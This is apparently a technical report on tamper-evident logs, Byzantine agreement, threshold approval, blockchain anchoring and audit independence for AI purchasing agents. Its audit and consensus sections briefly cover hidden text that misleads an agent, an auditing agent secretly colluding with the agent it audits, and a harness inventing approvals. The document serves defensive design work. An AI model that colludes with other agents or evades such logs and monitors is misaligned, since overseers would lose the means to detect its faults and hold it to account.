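Honest nodes never disagree about the order of final entries, however slow the network is. But new entries become final only if the nodes' timeouts, which double after each failed change of primary, eventually exceed the message delays. Castro and Liskov think this is likely in any real system if somebody eventually repairs the network. The file server they built on the protocol was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

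### What the shared log rules out

The protocol guarantees that honest nodes record entries in the same order despite f faulty nodes, but not that the entries are true. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest node will then store it.

However, the nodes can enforce any rule that they can check against the log. If each approval may cover only one payment, all the honest nodes will reject a second payment that cites the manager's approval. This rule would have kept the duplicate €4,800 payment out of the log. Even without such a rule, nodes that receive the same request twice resend their earlier reply instead of adding another entry. But if a harness writes a new request for its second attempt, the nodes add a new entry.

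G still makes the debit alone, on the bank's systems. If G crashes after paying entry 57, it has to check its list of payments for that entry's number when it restarts, or it may pay it again.

Requiring agreement also weakens confidentiality, because every node needs to read the requests and a faulty one can leak them. B would see what the firm pays B's competitors unless the firm kept a separate log for each supplier.

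### Logs that assume nobody lies

Many companies use protocols such as Raft and Paxos, which assume that nodes may crash but never send false information. These need only 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f crashed nodes. A leader sends each entry to the other nodes and commits it once a majority, including the leader, has stored it.

In a three-node log with nodes A, B and G, any two nodes form a majority. If the leader, A, is dishonest, it can send B the entry "pay €4,800" and send G the entry "approval withdrawn" for the same position in the log. A can then commit the first entry with B and the second with G, leaving the two honest nodes with different histories.

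A can also cause this without being the leader. Suppose A and G have committed entry 57, B has missed it, and B stands for election as leader. A should refuse to vote for B because B's log is behind. If A votes for B anyway, B wins with two votes and commits a different entry 57, even though B has followed the rules.

*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to prove which node was responsible for either attack, but doesn't prevent them. The leader signs a hash that covers each new entry and all the earlier ones. Other nodes sign when they store an entry or vote for a leader, and the log keeps certificates containing a majority's signatures. After a conflict, an auditor collects the nodes' records and finds the first position where two honest nodes have different entries. If both entries come from the same leader's term, the leader's signatures prove that it signed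 conflicting entries. If they come from different terms, the certificates identify a node that signed for one entry and also voted for a leader whose log should have disqualified it.

The method identifies at least one responsible node whenever two honest nodes' logs conflict, but it may miss others that took part. If a leader sends every node the same false entry, the logs don't conflict, so the auditor can't detect it.

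With four servers in different US data centres and 256-byte entries, peak throughput was 87.8% of ordinary Raft's, and latency rose by 46%, or 44 milliseconds. In OpenCBDC, open-source software for a central bank's digital currency, throughput fell by 2.2% and latency rose by 14.5%, or 326 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues calculate that replicating an entry to another node adds 162 bytes of traffic, compared with 388 for PeerReview, even with PeerReview's exchanges between auditors turned off. A firm that already runs Raft could therefore adopt this improvement with modest overhead.

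### Approval by m of n

With threshold approval, G pays only if at least m of n named approvers have signed the instruction. Suppose the firm requires signatures from two of its three managers. Both sign the same text, which includes the payee, the amount and a unique payment number, and G checks the signatures and counts the different signers. A thief with only one manager's key can't authorise a payment, and the firm can still make payments when one manager is on holiday.

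If a payment needs approval from m of n approvers, m dishonest approvers can force one through, and n − m + 1 can block one. Raising m makes forcing a payment harder and blocking one easier.

The approvers don't keep a shared log, so different groups can approve conflicting payments. If a payment needed approval from two of the four managers, two could approve buying the cartridges from B while the other two approved buying them from C. If it needed three, at least two managers would have to approve both payments, and one of them would probably notice the conflict.

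Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes a free Python library of the same name that can require a minimum number of approvals before an agent takes a critical action. If only the firm's own software counts the approvals, whoever controls that software can skip the count, so the bank should count them too.

### Why the nodes should vote on one proposal

Running the purchasing agent on all four nodes and doing whatever most copies propose can fail, because replication requires every node to get the same result from the same inputs. Rounding and random sampling can make copies of one language model choose differently. One copy might propose ordering 200 cartridges from B, another 200 from C, and a third 180 from B, while the fourth proposes no order because it judges that the firm has enough. A majority requires three matching proposals, so the firm orders nothing. If each copy sent its own order,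 the firm would receive 580 cartridges.

Castro and Liskov had a simpler version of this problem, because each copy of their file server would have recorded a slightly different time for the same change. In their solution, the primary chooses one value and attaches it to the request, and the nodes vote on both together. Similarly, one node can run the model and the others can vote on the purchase order it writes. A faulty primary could still send every node the same bad value, so the nodes need a fixed rule for rejecting it, such as a list of approved suppliers and a price limit. Castro and Liskov also suggest taking the median of several nodes' values, which works for clock readings but not for choosing a supplier.

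If a language model only writes the proposal, the nodes that check and order it can run ordinary deterministic code, and classical Byzantine guarantees hold for those nodes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is therefore too broad in concluding that these guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents. One reason it gives is that the agents' outputs are neither deterministic nor verifiable.

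Letting the agents talk until they agree has worked badly, at least with small models. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. In most of the failed runs, the agents stalled rather than agreeing on a bad value. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%, so models much larger than these might do considerably better.

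Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures with a 3-billion-parameter model, even when there were enough honest agents for a classical algorithm to succeed. They then removed the few highest and lowest values before each agent made its next proposal. In one setting, with 15 honest agents and two faulty ones, this raised the success rate from one run in ten to all ten. The faulty agents were instructed to push towards the extremes, which are exactly what this filter removes. The filter also needs values that can be sorted, so it wouldn't help the agents choose a supplier.

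*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) has several models judge a single proposal. An agent proposing a change to a cloud system submits the exact change and its evidence. Two, four or seven validators with different roles, drawn from different model families, each examine the proposal in isolation. Each signs a vote that includes the hashes of the change and the evidence. A separate gate makes the change only if the weighted votes for it reach a threshold and no validator with a veto confidently objects.

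On invented scenarios, an agent that checked its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. The validator panels approved 0.3%, or about two in 600 trials, and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. Panels in which every validator used the same small model approved 21% of unsafe proposals, so extra votes alone did not make the system safer.

### Anchoring a log on a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many nodes keep identical using an agreement protocol. Anyone can add an entry to a public blockchain for a fee. A firm can publish a hash of its own log there so that later changes to the log can be detected, a practice called anchoring.

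Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a design for agents. Node A would use it like this:

1. The recorder stores each action as an event with eight fields, including what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what the software executed and what changed.
2. It links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of, say, 100 events. The root of batch t is M_t.
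3. It computes R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1)), so a missing batch would break the sequence.
4. It sends R_t to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the batch number, the sender's address and the time.

To check the payment record later, B needs the record, its inclusion proof and access to the blockchain. B computes M_t from the record and the proof, combines it with the previous root, and compares the result with the published R_t. If they match, the record existed in this form by the time the blockchain accepted R_t, and the firm can't replace it now without B noticing.

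The record may still be false. If the harness invents an approval and anchors it on Monday, the firm will have lasting proof that the false record existed that day. The blockchain's nodes agree only that someone submitted a hash, and they have no access to the payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that the recorder does not guarantee completeness.

B and G must also know which blockchain address belongs to the firm. If the firm gave them different addresses, it could anchor a different log at each address, and both logs would pass verification.

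The recorder added about 48 microseconds per event. The cost of anchoring depends on the batch size and the choice of network. These are the projected costs for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

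The projections combine assumed prices with measurements from 100 transactions on a test network. An intruder can rewrite any events recorded since the last anchor without contradicting a published root. A purchasing agent that recorded one event a minute would take 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100, so the firm should anchor at fixed times instead of waiting for a full batch.

In tests on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork. Without anchoring, it detected no forks. The hash chain alone caught edits at nine of ten positions, but this overstates the protection a plain chain gives, because the simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later hashes.

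Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the methods they considered, only anchoring on a public blockchain needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. They didn't test the alternatives, and they accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can choose one in advance. The firm, the supplier and the bank already have contracts with one another, so they could name a log in those contracts. A blockchain would be more useful in a dispute with a stranger, such as the owner of a website that the agent had damaged.

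Anchoring also doesn't delay the action. A pays first and publishes the root later, and if the blockchain is unavailable, A continues without it.

### A file edit and a large payment

Whether a vote is worth the wait depends on the action. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, q the share of wrong actions that the vote stops, and L the loss from each wrong action. Let s be the chance that the vote blocks a good action, K the cost of sorting that out, and D the cost of voting and waiting. A vote pays for itself if

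p·q·L > D + (1 − p)·s·K

Suppose the agent edits a stock spreadsheet 500 times a day, 1% of the edits are wrong, and an employee can restore the old version in a minute. Keeping the old versions is then better protection than requiring a vote, because even a perfect vote would save only five minutes a day. A vote with the 3.1% false-rejection rate from He and Yu's tests would block about 15 good edits a day, and each might also take a minute to review. If each vote took 1.45 seconds, the median for their lowest-risk changes, the agent would spend another 12 minutes a day waiting.

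Now suppose the agent wants to pay €250,000 for a machine. If one such payment in 1,000 is wrong and the firm can't recover the money, the expected loss is €250 per payment. If delays and false alarms cost €10 per payment, a vote would pay for itself by stopping one wrong payment in 25. He and Yu's median time for high-risk changes was 4.12 seconds, but even if two managers took all afternoon, the delay would hardly matter for an invoice due in 30 days. He and Yu did not test financial transactions, but voting on this payment would be worthwhile even with much worse results than theirs.

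He and Yu's own risk score also differs between the two actions. It starts from the largest of three numbers: the change's irreversibility, the sensitivity of the data, and the reach of the change multiplied by the privileges it needs. The first two have adjustable weights. An irreversible action can therefore get a high score even if it affects only one record. Thin or outdated evidence raises the score further, and higher scores lead to larger panels.

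A file edit is reversible only until somebody relies on it. If the file contains a payee's bank details, a wrong edit could send the next payment to a thief, and restoring the old version wouldn't bring the money back. A firm should therefore decide which edits need a vote based on what uses the file.

### When the network splits

The four-node log needs votes from three nodes to make an entry final. If a broken connection separates A and B from G and R1, neither side can finalize new entries, so their histories can't conflict. The nodes can continue once the connection returns. If only R1 loses its connection, A, B and G can continue, but all three must vote, so a faulty node among them can stop the log by not voting.

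If agreement between two nodes were enough in an emergency, A and B could cancel order 7114 while G and R1 committed the payment for it, and the two histories would conflict even though every node was honest.

A safer plan is to agree beforehand what each node may do on its own. G might pay known suppliers up to a total of €500 a day and A might go on editing files, but the €250,000 payment would wait. The parties would reconcile their logs afterwards. Threshold approval works better during a split, because the managers can sign without contacting one another, and G can pay as soon as enough signatures reach it by any route.

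## How independent the verifying nodes are

With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, the firm can't get cosignatures for two conflicting logs unless at least three witnesses are faulty. B and G can't tell from the threshold how likely that is, because it depends largely on whether the witnesses fail separately or together.

If each of seven witnesses independently has a 1% chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, the chance of losing three or more is about one in 29,000. But if all seven run in one cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account controls them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the chance of that takeover is also 1%, losing all seven is about 300 times as likely as losing three or more independent witnesses.

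### Seven witnesses in one cloud account

Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, used a system of jointly signing nodes, which Blockworks' *Multichain* compares to a wallet that needs several signatures. But all the nodes ran in the chief executive's personal cloud account, according to a company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). After Chinese police detained him in May 2023, the node operators found that they had lost access to their servers, which adding more nodes to the same account would not have prevented.

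W1 to W7 belong to seven organisations but could still have the same problem, because all seven might hire the same company to run their servers. B and G should find out who administers each witness, which cloud account it uses, where its signing key is kept, which software it runs and who pays for it. The threshold tolerates two faulty witnesses, so no more than two should share any of these. If three share a cloud account, one stolen password could compromise all three and defeat the threshold.

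A cloud outage is less dangerous than a stolen password because offline witnesses can't sign anything false. Losing three of the seven witnesses would still stop the log.

### Shared keys and shared code

The witnesses check only signatures and Merkle proofs, so it doesn't matter whether their owners use the same language model. Their independence depends more on whether they share keys or code.

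For example, all seven witnesses might keep their keys in one signing service. Microsoft (2023) describes how attackers obtained one of its signing keys and used forged login tokens to access email at about 25 organisations. An attacker who broke into the witnesses' signing service could likewise produce all seven cosignatures.

Shared code creates a similar risk. If all seven witnesses use the same library to check consistency proofs, a bug in it could make them all accept the same invalid proof. They could use separately written programs instead, but those don't always fail independently.

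### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1978, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Predictions of its reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

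Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the versions had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

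Four programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. But programs with different mistakes also failed together. Knight and Leveson say in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the same inputs sometimes triggered faults in unrelated parts of the programs.

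The critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis, blamed the results on students working without a rigorous development process. Knight and Leveson reply that the critics' experiments had not tested for independence. A later NASA project, with 20 programs from four universities, used a method similar to the critics' and also found that failures were not independent. The critics' explanation so far looks weak, though Knight and Leveson caution that their own result may not extend to other kinds of programs.

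Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a majority would have failed on about one per million.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. Each of the seven witnesses could therefore run a different program, but if one model wrote all seven, they might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. A mistake in the specification could also end up in every version.

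### Models that make the same mistakes

A shared model matters when nodes use it to make judgments, such as whether an order looks sensible. Suppose n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors. Their votes are worth about as much as those of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where correlation makes the average of n answers less precise. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. Even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1 / 0.5, or two.

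*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on less than one pair on average. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

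Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, and the results could overstate how similar the models' mistakes are. The models were also classifying sentences, which is a different task from auditing payments.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture, or if both were more accurate. Using better models may therefore not make verifying nodes more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they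 have nothing in common.

Using different models is still worthwhile, as the results of He and Yu's mixed panels suggest.

### Two firms that use the same model

Suppose a firm's agent and its supplier's order-checking agent run on the same model. The firm needs 200 cartridges, which the supplier sells in boxes of ten, but the firm's agent misreads the catalogue and orders 200 boxes. The supplier's agent may misread the catalogue in the same way and accept the order as normal. Hidden text that misleads one agent might also mislead the other.

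B's signed receipt would still be good evidence that the firm ordered 200 boxes, because ordinary code checks A's signature and issues the receipt. The shared model only makes the agents' agreement about the quantity less convincing. A fixed rule that holds any order over twice the usual size until a person checks it would be a better safeguard than a third agent running the same model.

### One cause that defeats every checker

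Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. Suppose k checkers have something in common, such as a model, that makes them all miss a fault with probability γ. If this doesn't happen, each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that the fault escapes all of them is

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

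With γ = 0.05, q = 0.2 and four checkers, the probability that all four miss a fault is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^4, or 5.2%. Without the shared cause, it would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%. Adding a fifth checker with the same weakness would reduce the 5.2% only to 5.0%, but adding one without that weakness, which independently missed 20% of faults, would reduce it to 1.0%.

Adding similar checkers can't bring the result below γ, but this limit exists only if some faults are certain to defeat every such checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, with pointing out that correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't prove that such faults exist. Some faults may just be harder to spot than others, in which case each extra checker still has some chance of finding them.

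If each checker has a 10% chance of missing a fault and the correlation between checkers' misses is about 0.44, the common-cause model and the difficulty model both predict that a fault escapes two checkers 4.9% of the time. With nine checkers, the common-cause model predicts 4.6% and the difficulty model predicts 0.9%. Only tests with three or more checkers at once could show which model is closer to the truth.

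### A supplier who gains from a false receipt

A node's operator can have a reason to lie even if the node shares no keys, software or staff with the others. Suppose B ships 150 cartridges and signs a receipt saying that it shipped 200. B profits from the false receipt even though its systems are entirely separate from the firm's.

A signed statement is more convincing when it goes against the signer's interests. If B acknowledges receiving €4,800, it admits that it owes the firm cartridges, so the firm can reasonably rely on the acknowledgement. B's statement that it has delivered them is much less convincing without the carrier's record or a warehouse count.

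Collusion is harder to detect. Suppose a buyer at the firm and a salesperson at B agree to inflate the price and split the difference. The order, receipt and bank payment will all match because the firm did agree to the price and pay it. The auditor would need evidence from someone outside the arrangement, such as quotes from other suppliers.

Witnesses can collude too. If the firm pays all seven, they all have the same reason to please it. B and G could reduce this risk by choosing and paying some of the witnesses themselves. A witness that signs both histories also risks being caught, because B and G could prove what it did by comparing its two signatures.

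### Three grades for an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Grade | Principal (P): who controls the auditor? | Substrate (S): what do the auditor and the agent share? | Evidence (E): what tampering would the records reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | None, because the agent wrote them |
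| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm pays | At most a cloud provider | Later changes by the operator or provider |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No trained model, and no route for obtaining data | Records that were false when the provider created them |

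Signed records under witnessed checkpoints get a 2 for evidence. A 3 requires attestation or proof that the stated model produced the output. A 3 is generous for attestation, because attested software can still record false inputs. An auditor can get a 3 for substrate by using models from other vendors or fixed checks that anyone can repeat.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the manufacturing firm hires an accounting firm, which uses an agent on the same model and tools to examine A's cosigned log. The audit gets 2 for principal, 0 for substrate and 2 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

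The grades do not measure completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The signature on such a reading can be valid even if half the page is missing, so they require each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covers and what it leaves out.

The grades also assume that the parties don't collude outside the channels the grades cover. B is a separate organisation that the firm pays, so applying the table mechanically would give it a 2 for principal even though it profits from a false receipt. The protocol calls for conflict-of-interest declarations, but an auditor would have to read them.

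### Where the detection figures come from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an imaginary agent that compares orders, invoices and deliveries, and consider four faults:

- Hidden text in a supplier's note suppresses a warning.
- A duplicate invoice names a different payee.
- An operator rewrites the log.
- The auditor's agent secretly cooperates with the agent it audits.

They conclude that an internal team using the same model family and the provider's logs would detect and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. No one measured this in a real audit. The figure is an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, multiplied by a 9.9% chance that its agent catches a fault the first agent missed. The 9.9% is based on the assumptions that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause.

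Varying the 60% and the 90% within ranges the researchers considered plausible gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults the human team would find by itself.

These are the results for several kinds of audit, using the fault that each is least likely to catch:

| Audit | P, S, E | Overall grade | Modelled chance of catching and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
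| External firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate substrate, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate substrate, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| External firm, different vendor, witnessed records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| External firm, separate substrate, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the zeros don't depend on the chosen probabilities. They do depend on the assumption that the provider's logs would never reveal a rewritten log or secret cooperation. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the fixed checks at the top substrate grade help only with the faults they directly test for.

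The model has no penalty for false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged every payment would score perfectly.

### Should the weakest grade decide?

The case for using the lowest grade is that an attacker needs only one weakness. A bribed auditor can approve anything, an auditor running the same model as the agent may miss what the agent missed, and false records can support any account of events. An average would let a strong grade hide a fatal weakness. For example, the regulator's auditor in the table averages 2.3, but its modelled chance of detecting a rewritten log is zero.

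However, a 2 for principal and a 2 for substrate may not represent equal protection. If the researchers had split one of the levels in two, some audits' overall grades would change even though the audits themselves had not. In the table, the internal team with an overall grade of 1 outperforms one of the external firms with a 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated results for all 64 combinations and compared several rules. These are the shares in which each rule gave an audit too much or too little credit for its worst case:

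| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Three grades multiplied together | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Multiplying the grades also ranked the audits slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them worked about as well as taking the lowest, and better if self-review was assumed to have a 20% chance of reporting a fault instead of none. All these comparisons use the researchers' own model as the standard, so they don't show which rule would work best in practice.

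The lowest grade is a reasonable warning that an audit has a serious weakness, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two audits. Publishing all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require, is more useful. If B suspects that the firm rewrote its log, B should look mainly at the evidence grade, because anyone can check a Merkle proof, whatever model they use. If B is worried that hidden text fooled the firm's agent, the substrate grade matters more.

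## Cross-node checks and single-machine logs compared in deployment

A supplier that suspects the firm of rewriting its log needs different evidence from an auditor who suspects a missing payment. Few firms will want to pay for every kind of evidence, so the choice of method depends on which threats matter, what each method costs to run, and whether anyone can make the other parties take part.

### Eight threats and five kinds of record

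The comparison assumes an attacker who fully controls node A and wants to deceive the supplier, the bank or the auditor. The plain log is an ordinary file on A, and the hash-chained log is a file on A whose latest hash the firm has signed. For the witnessed log, B and G require cosignatures from five of the seven witnesses. For receipts, B and G sign what they received, and an auditor reconciles their lists with A's log. For replicated agreement, A, B, G and R1 keep a shared log, and G makes only the payments recorded in it.

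A later edit changes one entry without updating the stored hashes, whereas a full rewrite recalculates all of them and signs the result. "Detectable" means that a check would reveal the problem if someone ran it afterwards.

| Threat | Plain log | Hash-chained log | Witnessed log | Receipts with reconciliation | Replicated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later edit | Not covered | Detectable, by recomputing the chain | Detectable, by recomputing the hashes | Detectable, if B or G recorded the same detail | Prevented, with at most one faulty node |
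| Full rewrite | Not covered | Detectable, only if an outsider kept an old hash | Detectable, for entries under a cosigned checkpoint | Detectable, if B or G recorded the same detail | Prevented, with at most one faulty node |
| False entry | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Detectable, if B or G would have seen the real event | Prevented, only if the entry breaks a rule that the nodes check |
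| Omission | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Detectable, if the action reached an honest B or G | Prevented for payments through an honest G, but not by other routes |
| Split view | Detectable, if readers compare whole logs | Detectable, if readers compare signed hashes | Prevented, with at most two faulty witnesses | Detectable, if the versions differ on something B or G recorded | Prevented, with at most one faulty node |
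| Wrong model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Detectable, if an honest model vendor signs which model it ran | Not covered |
| Lost machine | Not covered without a backup | Not covered without a backup | Detectable, but the witnesses can't restore the entries | Detectable, and B's and G's lists replace part of the log | Prevented, because three copies remain |
| Collusion | Not covered (the firm needs no accomplice) | Not covered (the firm needs no accomplice) | Prevented for split views, with up to two dishonest witnesses | Not covered, if the accomplice is the counterparty | Not covered, because A and one accomplice make two faulty nodes |

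The duplicated payment was missing from A's log, so neither a hash chain nor seven witnesses would have revealed it. A firm that mainly worries about payments missing from the log should start by comparing the bank's monthly statement with the agent's log, which needs no new technology. Witnesses are more useful to B, which can't see the firm's bank statement and may one day have to argue about what the log used to contain.

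Replicated agreement has the most "prevented" cells, but those results depend on how many nodes are faulty. If the firm is dishonest, A is the one faulty node that a four-node system can tolerate. Tolerating A and one accomplice requires seven nodes, and three more organisations could then read the log.

### Delay, storage and keys

All of these methods are fast enough for the cartridge order, whose payment took the manager four minutes to approve. In the benchmarks described earlier, a signed local record took about 2 milliseconds, a Sello receipt took less than 1 millisecond before network delays, and cosigning a checkpoint took well under a second. A vote in the four-node log requires five messages in a row, from the harness's request to the nodes' replies. If each message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the vote takes at least 100 milliseconds.

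Delay matters more for an agent that makes thousands of small changes an hour. Its operator can let the agent continue and cover a batch of changes with one checkpoint, but the newest entries can be rewritten until that checkpoint.

Witnesses need very little storage. If A sent a 112-byte checkpoint to seven witnesses every hour, the checkpoints would total about 7 megabytes a year, not counting the consistency proofs. Replication requires four full copies. For an agent that writes 10,000 records a day, the four copies would total 14 to 29 gigabytes a year, based on Sharif's estimate for one copy. The disks are cheap, but three other organisations would hold the firm's data.

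Managing keys takes up more staff time, whereas a plain log needs no keys. To check a witnessed log, B has to know eight public keys (A's and those of the seven witnesses) and when each was valid. If the firm replaces its key every year, B must keep the old public keys for as long as it may need to prove an old order. In the four-node log, a node that loses its private key can't vote until the others accept a new one, and another failure before then would stop the log.

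### Privacy and deletion

The firm may have a legal duty to delete personal data, such as the name of the manager who approved a payment, but a log that allows deletions is weaker evidence. The logging package *halo-record* reduces the problem by storing hashes of an action's details and a redacted summary instead of the raw text. Its redaction looks for common patterns of secrets and personal data, so it can recognise a card number but will probably miss a sentence like "the usual approver is off sick".

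A hash doesn't hide a value that somebody can guess. Payments below €10,000 have only a million possible amounts in cents, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds and look for a match. A firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each value before hashing it and storing that number outside the log. To delete the value later, the firm erases both the value and the random number. The hash stays in the log, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can use the hash to check the value any more. The firm should therefore keep payment details until the time for disputing the payment has passed.

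Once other organisations hold copies, the firm can't delete the data without their help. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents will share an environment work out in advance which data will cross between them, so that each can check the flows against its own legal and contractual duties. For the purchase, the simplest precaution is to share only the fields needed for the comparison. Zhao and colleagues also suggest limiting who can access the second record and how long anyone can keep it.

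### Clocks and mismatches

Suppose the manager withdraws his approval at 09:05:00 by A's clock, and G debits the account at 09:04:58 by its own clock. If the clocks could differ by five seconds, the two logs can't show which came first. References between messages can show the order without clocks. If G's receipt contains the hash of A's instruction, G must have signed the receipt after A wrote the instruction. But the withdrawal and the debit don't refer to each other, so the firm and the bank need a rule, for example that a withdrawal takes effect when G acknowledges it.

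Some mismatches occur because the two parties use the same word differently. B might log "delivered" when the lorry leaves its warehouse, and the firm might log it when the lorry arrives. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents share a vocabulary for such words, and that both state the terms of a deal in a structured format before either commits to it. People could then review the terms, or software could compare them, before the goods move.

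Even matching records may not end a dispute. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. While the agent is negotiating, an employee realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's and seller's records of the sale could match in every detail, and the company would still have to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

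Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, during which either side can stop a transaction before it becomes final. One day would have been long enough to stop the second €4,800 payment, provided somebody compared the lists that day. The parties should also agree who bears the loss while they investigate, because otherwise the side that already has the money has little reason to hurry.

### Who pays

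Often one party pays for a record that another party needs. The bank would have to build a system for signed receipts, but its customers would get most of the benefit. Reconciliation is easier to fund because the firm recovers its own money when it finds a duplicate.

Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund it through a paid witness service. He says vendors adopt outside checks "because it closes deals", since a customer's security team has little reason to trust a log that the vendor could have rewritten. He also says insurers have started asking for such evidence. Kuan has a financial interest in both claims because he hopes to sell the service. Customers should also ask who can cancel the contract if the vendor pays the witness.

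### One organisation, a federation and open environments

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the interacting agents are certain to have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Suppose the manufacturing firm has one agent that plans purchases, another that places orders and a third that pays. The firm can require each to log its actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate outputs and changes in its state. It can also give every running copy of an agent its own identifier, assign each to a named employee and ban shared accounts. If all three agents use one login, G's list can't show which of them paid.

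The firm can also send all the agents' traffic through another team's gateway, which can serve as the second writer for internal audits. But even complete records may not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case it can be attributed only to the agents as a group.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. The firm, the supplier and the bank would be a federation if they agreed on such rules for their agents. The rules can make the following records a condition of taking part:

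1. A shared identity system links every agent to an organisation that the others can verify.
2. Each organisation keeps the part of the record that covers its own systems (its segment) and signs it. A's segment would cover the approval and the payment instruction, B's the order and dispatch, and G's the instruction it received and the debit.
3. All three segments use the same order and payment numbers, so that an auditor can join them.
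4. A shared log holds the segments or their hashes, and any participant can detect a later change.

A signed segment can still be false, but it commits the signer to one account of events. If G's segment contains two debits and A's contains one payment, each side has signed an account it will have to explain. Neither can quietly change its segment after seeing the other's, provided that the shared log is protected against a split view.

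The federation can suspend a participant that refuses to sign, a power no single firm has over its bank. It also needs someone to run the shared log and the identity system. Reid and colleagues warn that this will be harder if the participants build their agents with tools from vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that implement identity standards differently.

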